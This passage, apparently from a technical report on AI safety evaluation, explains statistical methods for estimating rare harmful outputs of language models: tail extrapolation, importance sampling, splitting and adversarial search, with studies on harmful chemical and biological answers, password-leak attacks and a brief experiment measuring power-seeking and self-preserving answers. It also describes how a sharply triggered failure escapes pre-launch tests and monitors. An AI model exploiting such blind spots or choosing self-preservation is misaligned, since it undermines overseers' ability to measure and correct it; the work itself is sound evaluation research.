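The highest figure is twice the lowest at one in 1,000, about the limit of the sample, and 11 times the lowest at one in a million. Using a 95% interval for the shape would widen the one-in-a-million range to about 6 to 600. These figures hold the scale, σ, fixed. Its standard error is about 22%, but including that uncertainty would narrow the range slightly, because samples that give too high an estimate of the shape tend to give too low an estimate of the scale.

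A safety claim usually needs the probability of reaching a fixed level of harm, which is even less certain. If the middle estimate implies that one output in a million exceeds a given level, about 1 in 30,000 would exceed it with a shape parameter of 0.37, and fewer than 1 in a trillion would with a shape parameter of 0.03.

More data reduces the uncertainty slowly. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes 576 exceedances, or about 11,500 outputs, and the one-in-a-million level then ranges from 27 to 56. A lower threshold would give more exceedances from the same 1,000 outputs, but many of them would be ordinary cases that may not follow the tail's pattern. Stronger assumptions can also reduce the standard error. Hill's estimator, which works only for positive shapes, has a large-sample standard error of ξ/√N, or 0.03 here instead of 0.17. It is more precise because it assumes in advance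 that the tail is not bounded and does not fall faster than a power law.

### Forecasting a language model's worst queries

Jones and colleagues needed a continuous measure to apply extreme value theory to language models, because a single answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't. They used the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to a given query shows the behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 answers to a query are harmful, its estimated elicitation probability is 0.003. Two queries that each got a harmless answer in an ordinary test can have very different elicitation probabilities.

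They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, so the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper's own formula has the wrong sign for b.)

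On the original scale, this means −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a billion, and one in 1,000 has at least one in a million. The exponent has fallen from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the line gives exponents of 4, 2.7 and 1.8, so the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.01%, the worst in 100,000 about 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 1.7%, which is far higher than that of any query in the test.

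Fitting a straight line here amounts to assuming a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ fixed at zero. This removes the parameter that caused most of the uncertainty in the severity example, but the choice can barely be tested, because an estimate of ξ from ten exceedances would have a standard error of about 0.32. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by the theorem on block maxima, which also allows the other two types, and partly by an analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows. The accuracy of the method's forecasts is a better argument for it.

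For the main experiment, they had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that four Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They forecast three quantities:

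| Quantity | Meaning | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries with an elicitation probability above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Probability that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. The figures for aggregate risk come from 1,000 evaluation queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries. For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of a key word in the answer, which is higher than the probability of the whole answer.

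Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also 1 in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is over 99%. A developer who looked only for especially dangerous queries would find none, although at least one harmful answer would be almost certain.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts and 72% of the log-normal ones.

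If the average error and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method needs a reasonably large evaluation set. With 100 evaluation queries and a deployment of 10,000, its average error was 2.15, slightly worse than the log-normal method's 2.10. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries cut its error by 0.68 on average and the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

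Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to real use, sampling at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for useful instructions in any wording. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set. In another experiment, they varied the model's instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.06, half that of the log-normal method, but the two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers combined ten questions into one measure.

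None of these deployments was more than about three orders of magnitude larger than its evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation". Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, so the line would have to stay straight about twice as far as anyone had checked.

### Tests by other researchers

Angell and colleagues later used extreme value theory to forecast worst-query risk on 7,725 harmful queries, with 30% as the evaluation set and the rest as the deployment set. They take the result to show that such forecasts work on unseen queries. The test was mild because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The queries were also paraphrases of 309 originals, 25 for each, so a random split would put versions of nearly every original in both sets.

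Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. For 85,601 real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested 11 models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and fitted the line to the top ten of 44 prompts. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

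These figures overstate the usual error, because they come from the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, and the evaluation sets were less than half as large as the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. But larger samples didn't reliably make the forecasts accurate. In a related experiment with the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum always forecast for ten times as many prompts as they had fitted. The average forecast was too low when they fitted 1,000 prompts and too high when they fitted 25,000. The queries in the earlier study probably made a smooth tail more likely, because they all came from one set of instructions to one model, while real prompts cover many topics.

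Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a line fitted this way to the top ten scores tends to rise too fast. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from about 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment contains. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases. A tail that is heavier than exponential on the scale of the scores lowers the forecast relative to the true value, and a lighter one raises it. The remaining source of error is a rare kind of query missing from the evaluation set, which can make a forecast far too low.

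### A failure mode that leaves no trace

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends a dangerous dose 90% of the time when a message contains a certain garbled drug name, which one message in a million does. On all other messages it behaves as in the earlier example, where the line predicts a worst elicitation probability of 1.7% among a million messages. A test of 1,000 messages has a 99.9% chance of missing the garbled name. If it does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary failures, and the line describes only those. A million messages have a 63% chance of including the name at least once, in which case the worst elicitation probability is 90% rather than the predicted 1.7%.

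Statistical uncertainty in the fit doesn't cover this error. The confidence interval for the line could be narrow because it is calculated on the assumption that all the scores come from one tail. A more sophisticated forecasting method wouldn't help either. As Schwarzer and Niekum put it, if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

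The rule of three doesn't have this weakness, because its 0.3% bound for 1,000 clean tests covers failures from all causes combined. Extrapolating from the same 1,000 messages can give a far lower figure, but only because it relies on an assumption about the tail.

This objection is weaker when failures come in degrees. If messages with slightly misspelled drug names also raised the probability of a dangerous dose, some of them might appear in the test and raise the extrapolated line. The objection is strongest for faults with a sharp trigger, where an input that almost sets off the failure looks exactly like a harmless one.

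*Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that simple extreme value methods gave no particular cause for concern about rainfall in Venezuela before 1999. In December 1999, 410 mm of rain fell in one day at an airport on the coast. The previous record there, according to *Dragon-kings* (2012), was 140 mm in data going back to 1961.

*Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) found that the disaster was compatible with a model fitted above the 97th percentile of rainfall but not with one fitted above the 99th. In theory it should be the other way round, since higher thresholds should give a better approximation. One possible explanation is that the record mixes different kinds of rain, each with its own tail. *Dragon-kings* describes a later study by Süveges and Davison that sorted the rainfall into three types and could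 account for the disaster. But that study included the disaster in its data, so it doesn't show that anyone could have identified the dangerous type beforehand. Coles and Pericchi, however, argue that people could have anticipated the disaster by modelling the earlier records better.

### Does optimisation hide the second failure mode?

Optimisation can widen the gap between the forecast and the true risk by reducing the ordinary failures that the line is based on. If training squares every ordinary elicitation probability, one in a million becomes one in a trillion. The line keeps its slope but moves down, and the forecast for a million messages falls from 1.7% to about 0.03%. But if the training never included the garbled drug name, the assistant may still recommend a dangerous dose for 90% of the messages that contain it.

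Schwarzer and Niekum reach the same conclusion from their analysis of the errors. Training that lowers the scores of common inputs more than those of rare ones makes the underestimate worse, even as average risk falls. Training may instead lower the rare scores more, which improves the forecast.

Their experiments don't settle which is more common. In one, a small Qwen3 model was instructed to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training the model directly against leaks lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the forecast became somewhat more accurate. But the training data included attacks of the same kind, so the result is weak evidence about failures that the developers have never seen.

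Heavy optimisation can also make a behaviour so rare that 100 sampled answers to a query usually include no examples of it. The estimated elicitation probability is then zero, so the query has no finite score and cannot be used to fit the line. Jones and colleagues had this problem on some topics, where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour after 100 answers each, and they had to sample 500.

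Schwarzer and Niekum propose optimising the model for accurate forecasts. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, the squared error on new passwords fell about 60-fold. Forecast accuracy then becomes a proxy objective, and optimising it can increase the risk being forecast. In an earlier version without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. It still needs examples of the rare prompts during training.

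### Checking and refitting the forecast

Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for monitoring as well as for decisions before launch. Developers would track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, compare it with the forecast and refit the line as data arrive. This answers many of the objections well, because a curved tail would show up as a growing gap between the line and the highest scores, and each refit would shorten the distance left to extrapolate.

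It would also expose the garbled drug name. In the pharmacy example, a score corresponding to 90% is far above the line's forecast for a million messages, and its probability under the line is about one in a billion. A single such message would show that the assistant has another failure mode. The chain can't get the same evidence before launch by fitting the line to 100 of its test messages and checking it against the other 900, because the drug name is probably missing from all 1,000.

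Whether the fault is discovered in time depends on the elicitation probability. At 90%, the first customer to send the message will probably receive the dangerous advice. At 20%, four in five such messages would get a safe answer, and a monitor that scored the query as well as the answer could find the fault before it harmed anyone. This would take a lot of compute, because a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a 20% elicitation probability requires 14 extra answers per query, or 14 million a day for the pharmacy. Estimating elicitation probabilities with less compute would help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its own estimates in these forecasts.

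Refitting therefore suits failures that a developer can tolerate once and then repair, but it offers much less protection if the first failure is catastrophic.

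## Sampling methods that make rare failures more frequent

Extrapolation infers the rate of rare failures from the pattern of more common ones. Testers can instead choose test cases that make rare failures more frequent, then correct the count for this oversampling. This method doesn't require them to assume a shape for the tail, but they must make every important failure more frequent, including those they don't know about.

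### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test cases from an altered population, the proposal distribution, in which failures are more common than in real use. The tester checks each case for a failure, multiplies each failure by a weight, and averages over all n cases:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(x) is 1 if case x ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the case's probability in real use, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. Each failure is weighted by the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), so if the proposal makes a case 500 times as common, a failure in that case counts as 1/500 of a failure.

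Suppose, as before, that the pharmacy's assistant recommends dangerous doses only when a customer asks about two medicines. Such questions make up 1 in 1,000 uses, and the assistant gets 1 in 100 of them dangerously wrong, so the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The chain runs 2,000 tests and makes half of them two-medicine questions, so it should expect ten failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If it finds ten, the estimate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 32%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million uses for the same precision, 500 times as many.

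The best possible proposal would draw only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every draw would then have a weight equal to the failure rate, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure rate, but it explains what makes other proposals good or bad. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative standard error into two parts:

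(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of draws that end in failure. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. In the pharmacy's test, r is 0.005 and D is zero, which gives the 32%. If D is large, a proposal can produce failures in nearly every draw and still give a poor estimate.

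The pharmacy can calculate its weights only if it knows how common two-medicine questions are, which it has to learn from real traffic. The randomness in a language model's answers is easier to handle, because anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of an answer. The weight is also a product with one factor per token, so small differences compound. If each token of a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the original model than under the proposal, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

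### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting methods reach a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to estimate.

In subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, the tester scores 1,000 random cases for severity, keeps the worst 100, and makes small random changes to these to get another 900. If a changed case is less severe than all 100, the tester discards it and counts the old case again. Further acceptance rules keep the cases above that level of severity in the same proportions as in real use. The tester keeps the worst 100 of the resulting 1,000 and repeats the process until enough cases are failures. If a tenth of the fifth population are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, from 4,600 tests. At that failure rate, an ordinary sample of 4,600 would have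 less than a 5% chance of containing any failures. The relative standard error would be about 21% if the cases in each population were independent, but it is larger in practice because many cases are near copies of one another.

Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often language models write extremely long responses, which waste computing power. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens each. In the next population, the longest tenth had at least 1,719, and in the one after that, at least 8,118. About a third of the last population reached the target of 20,000 tokens. This gave an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 responses in total. An ordinary sample of that size would contain about one such response on average.

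A weighted ensemble applies a similar idea to answers while the model is still writing them. Huber and Kim introduced the method in 1996 for physical simulations, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to text. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after a few tokens, when 990 look harmless and ten look worrying. The tester copies the worrying answers until there are 500 and thins the harmless ones to 500, but keeps each group's total weight the same. Each worrying answer now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The model then finishes all 1,000 answers. If five of the worrying ones end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

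The model generates every token as usual, so the tester needs no separate proposal distribution. Liu and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers. Poor grouping only makes it less precise.

All splitting methods need some sign of progress towards the failure. A sharp trigger, like the garbled drug name in the previous section, may give no such sign, and subset simulation would then find the fault only by chance.

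### Searching for failures and measuring their rate

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make a system fail. Suppose a tester rewrites questions to the pharmacy's assistant 5,000 times, each time building on whichever version came closest to a dangerous answer, and finds 40 failures. The resulting 0.8% depends on the tester's skill as much as on the assistant. The tester can't correct it with weights, because nobody knows the probability that the search would produce each question. Subset simulation also concentrates on the worst cases, but it tracks how much probability it discards at each stage.

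Search is often the better choice for developers who want to find failures to fix, but they need an estimate of the failure rate to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested reinforcement-learning agents in simulated driving and humanoid control in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The finished agents failed too rarely for the team to learn from those failures which situations were dangerous, so they trained a predictor on the failures of related but weaker agents. They then tested the finished agents more often in situations the predictor rated as dangerous, and weighted the results to keep the estimated failure rates unbiased. This took minutes to hours, instead of the days ordinary testing needed. The method saves time only if strong agents tend to fail in the same situations as weak ones. If training has removed those failures and left others,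 the tests will be concentrated in the wrong situations.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's most likely next one. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, split each sampled internal activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combined every such part with every remainder. A sample of 1,000 activations thus gives a million combinations, but the method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

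If a search finds a failure whose exact probability is known, that probability is a lower bound on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses this fact. If a search finds three different dangerous answers to one question, with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in a million, the assistant's failure rate on that question is at least 7 in a million. This bound is certain however the search worked, provided the judge is right that all three answers are dangerous.

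Complete answers are usually too improbable for such a sum to be useful. If each token has a probability of one half, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The method therefore assumes that a harmful opening makes the whole answer harmful, so it can stop after the opening and count every continuation as harmful. An opening of 20 such tokens has a probability of about 1 in a million. The assumption would fail for an answer that named a dangerous dose and then warned against it.

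### One in 10,000 from 500 answers

Angell and colleagues study how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They gave five models 313 harmful queries, without any tricks to get around the models' training. For each query, they compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer | Queries with at least one, 10,000 answers |
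|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking by number of queries with harmful answers also depended on how many answers were sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in tests with few answers per query, but to more of them after about 1,000 answers per query.

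Judge errors could explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries, even if the model never gave a harmful one. However, the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. If it wrongly flags harmless answers at a similar rate for both models, these errors can't explain most of the 74.0%.

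Angell and colleagues estimated the rate of harmful answers for each query without sampling 10,000 answers. They built a proposal distribution by shifting the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. A larger shift produces more harmful answers but makes the importance weights more uneven. They chose the settings by comparing many versions on a tenth of the queries, then used a single proposal for every query. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, with 500 answers used to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

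The evidence is weakest at the lowest rate, 1 in 10,000. A query with that true rate should produce one harmful answer on average in the 10,000 reference answers, and a count of one is compatible with any rate from 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out queries with no harmful answers in the reference sample, which pushes the remaining reference rates upwards. For some queries the method gave far lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which is too low to check with an ordinary sample of any feasible size.

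Because these estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could study the effect of wording. They found that rewording a query could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude across the 25 paraphrases mentioned in the previous section. The worst of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse), but they also drew fresh answers by ordinary sampling. In a subset of 100 queries, with 100 answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

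Their forecasts for unseen queries, which the previous section described, use a simple formula. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the evaluation queries have a rate above 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. Unlike the straight-line forecasts of Jones and colleagues, this formula doesn't extrapolate. It gives a probability of zero for any level above the highest rate in the evaluation set, however many new queries there are.

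### Rarer events and less access

Checking an estimate of one in a billion by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion samples for a 10% standard error. Yang and colleagues avoided this by studying events whose rates they could calculate another way, mainly the appearance of a given token in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. They sampled ordinary continuations and, at each step until the token appeared, added up the probability that it would come next, so continuations without the token also contributed information. For the rarest events, these reference rates had standard errors of about 1%. This method rarely works for real failures, because a judge usually has to read the whole answer to identify one.

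Iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then uses the copy as the proposal distribution. For events on GPT-2 Small with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Ordinary sampling needed 92 million, roughly the number given by the rule of three, because a sample with no events gives an estimate of zero. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples. Including training and other computation reduces the saving from a factor of about 84,000 to 949. For one event with a rate of 0.26%, the method took 59 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

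The reduction in samples was also smaller for events that could happen in more ways. When three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the method reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090. When they could appear in any order, the largest reduction was a factor of 196, although that event was about three times as common.

Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensembles on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. For one prompt, they used about a million ordinary samples to estimate the rate of highly toxic stories at 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of their method needed 2.2 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same precision. It grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activations at first, and by their toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout needed 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling. Judging by the spread Liu and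 colleagues report for this prompt, Angell and colleagues' method needed 1.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling.

The average of 40 runs was within 1% to 4% of the reference for several versions. The closeness is partly luck, because the averages and the reference each have standard errors of about a quarter. Better evidence for the method is that the best version returned zero in only about 3% of runs, whereas ordinary sampling with the same 14,336 samples would do so 84% of the time.

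*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* returned to Wu and Hilton's setting, with models of one to four layers and tokens with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rarest rates. The paper proposes a splitting method that works on activations. How it ranks against the others depends on how errors are penalised. If tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates count equally, splitting usually does better. Wu and Hilton's main measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 for a true rate q and an estimate p. It penalises a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and under it quadratic logit decomposition does better.

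Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted all the estimates using the known true rates, which would be impossible if the rates were unknown. The paper's replacement loss stays finite at zero, but the paper's comparison is still uncertain for the rarest tokens. The reference sample contained about 4.3 billion inputs, so a token with a rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times, giving a relative standard error of 48%.

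Eshra and colleagues' method needs the least access. It uses only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the prompts are random sequences of word fragments, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the small model that defines the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. In four comparisons, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues make claims about accuracy only for the range of rates covered by those comparisons.

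| Method | Access needed | Rarest rate checked | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 ordinary answers per query |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights and a training signal related to the event | About 1 in a billion | Sums of next-token probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues | Control over sampling; activations for the best versions | 1.24 in 100,000 | About a million ordinary samples |
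| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Activations and output weights | About 1 in a billion | About 4.3 billion ordinary samples |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Estimates down to 2.3 in 10,000, only partly checked | Ordinary sampling in four comparisons |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | Token probabilities and activations | Any rate, but only a lower bound | None needed, because the bound has a proof |

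The lowest rates in the table come from events defined by single tokens. Nobody in this group has checked an estimated rate of harmful answers much below 1 in 10,000.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose an assistant has two failure modes. Failure A has a rate of 0.00001 and failure B a rate of 0.0001, so the total is 0.00011. The testers know only about A. Their proposal produces A in half of its draws and B in one draw in a million. Each A then has a weight of 0.00002. In 1,000 draws, the testers see about 500 cases of A and almost certainly none of B. Their estimate is about 0.00001 with a relative standard error of 3%, but the true total rate is eleven times as high.

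The estimate is still unbiased because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. About once in 1,000 repetitions of the test, a B appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1, 900 times the true rate. The backtests of the losing strategy were also right on average, although nearly every one was wrong.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold for a failure after sampling. Under the original threshold, the reference rate was 4.4 in 100,000, and Angell and colleagues' method gave 4.5. Under the lower threshold, the reference rate rose to 28.9 in 100,000, but the method's estimate from the same samples rose only to 12.1, because the proposal favoured the original, more extreme failures. Weighted ensembles gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0. The comparison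 is a little unfair because testers could build a new proposal for the new definition, but they would have no reason to do so if they didn't know that their original definition or examples were incomplete.

Optimisation can cause under-coverage. Yang and colleagues train their proposal to raise a score that correlates with the event, and the proposal can do this by repeatedly producing a few easily found versions of the event. They limit this repetition by penalising the proposal for moving away from the original model, but acknowledge that the penalty can't recover kinds of failure that the score misses. Angell and colleagues' method starts from examples of the behaviour, but developers who have already trained away every failure they know about have few examples of the failures that remain.

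### Can testers detect under-coverage?

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. For k observed failures with weights w, its ratio to the actual number is

(Σw)²/(k × Σw²).

A low ratio is a good reason to distrust the estimate because it means that a few failures dominate it, but a high ratio is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. In the example with failures A and B, every observed failure has the same weight, so the ratio is at its maximum of 1. Yang and colleagues use the ratio to adjust training but warn that it can't rule out failures missing from the sample.

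Another check is whether the weights of all draws, including harmless ones, average about 1. Missing B lowers this average by 0.0001, which is too little to detect when chance moves it by about 0.03 in 1,000 draws.

Squared relative error can make poor estimates look good even when they are compared with known rates, because an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while one ten times too high has an error of 81. Yang and colleagues found that one of their rarest events had the worst estimates, mostly far too low, but the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling. For an event with a rate of 1 in 10 billion, ordinary sampling with 128 samples would have an average error of about 78 million, so an estimator that always returned zero would appear far better. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

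An ordinary sample is a better check when the missing failure is common enough to appear in it. If the estimate of 0.00001 were right, 30,000 ordinary uses would have a 0.4% chance of containing three or more failures. At the true rate, they would contain 3.3 failures on average, nearly all of them Bs. Testers could also build several proposals from different examples and see whether the estimates agree, but if the proposals all miss the same kind of failure, the estimates will agree and still be wrong.

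### Mixture proposals and the remaining guarantees

A mixture proposal draws some cases from the original distribution. If the testers take each answer from the original model with probability 10%, and from the altered model otherwise, every answer is at least a tenth as likely as it was originally, so no weight can exceed 10. The estimate's variance is at most about ten times that of ordinary sampling, however bad the altered model is.

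This limits the damage from B but doesn't make it much easier to find. The testers would need about 275,000 draws from the mixture to have a 95% chance of seeing a B, compared with 30,000 ordinary uses. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token instead of once per answer, which limits the weight much less tightly. With a 10% share for the original model, no token can contribute a factor above 10, but the weight of a 200-token answer could in theory reach 10²⁰⁰. They can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that later tokens leave the weight unchanged.

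When a proposal under-covers the failures, the guarantees that still hold are mostly lower bounds. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence bound, even with a terrible proposal, if the testers fix the proposal before the final draws. In the example, they could say that the failure rate is at least 5 in 10 million. The same argument works for weighted ensembles. It doesn't strictly apply to subset simulation, which can be slightly biased because the tester sets each threshold from the same cases used for the estimate. The problem is larger for the activation-based splitting method, which samples from a distribution fitted to real activations and may reach some activations that no possible text would produce.

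A valid upper bound needs a guarantee that the proposal hasn't made any failure too rare. The 10% mixture provides this guarantee, because each draw has at least a tenth of the original chance of ending in a failure. If n draws contain no failures, the bound is 30/n instead of 3/n. Without such a guarantee, a low estimate gives no upper bound, and testers who want one still have to run as many ordinary uses as the rule of three requires.

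## Failures the test cases do not represent

The rule of three and the other formulas based on failure counts assume that test cases and deployment cases come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the failure rate in testing differs from the rate in deployment. More test cases of the same kind reduce sampling error but not this difference.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an average accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random German pets would be 90.7%. The 94% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 100,000 pictures in the same proportions,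 the standard error would be 0.07 points, but the result would still be 3.3 points too high.

The error can be much larger for rare failures. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's assistant went dangerously wrong only on questions about two medicines, and only on 1 in 100 of those. If such questions make up 1% of test cases and 20% of real ones, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in the test and 1 in 500 in use, which is 20 times as high.

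### Capping the mismatch

A bound is still possible if no case is more than C times as likely in deployment as in the test. Let q(x) be the probability of case x in the test, p(x) its probability in deployment, and h(x) the probability that it ends in a failure. If p(x) ≤ C × q(x) for every x, then

Σ p(x)h(x) ≤ C × Σ q(x)h(x).

The deployed failure rate is therefore at most C times the tested one, so n tests without a failure give an upper confidence bound of about 3C/n on the deployed rate. With 3,000 such tests and a C of 20, the bound is 2% instead of 0.1%. Questions about two medicines make up a fifth of real use but only about 30 of those tests, so the assistant could be getting nearly 10% of such questions wrong.

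This bound assumes that h(x) is the same in the test and in use, and someone has to justify the value of C. The chain could estimate C for common kinds of question from its records of real conversations. But no finite C covers a kind of question that never appears in the test. If such questions make up 1% of real use, the deployed failure rate could be up to one percentage point above the bound for the other questions, however many tests the chain runs.

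### Dividing up the operating conditions

Engineers can reduce the mismatch by dividing the conditions of use into classes and estimating how common each class is. Wiesbrock develops this approach for obstacle detection on automatic trains, where each class combines features such as the weather, the type of track and the signals beside it. For example, if three in seven pictures show a dog and the dog is black in a third of those, the class "black dog" has a probability of one in seven. Testers can draw new cases in these proportions or reweight old results to match them. Combinatorial testing, a standard method for ordinary software, covers combinations of features about equally often, so its failure counts don't reflect real use.

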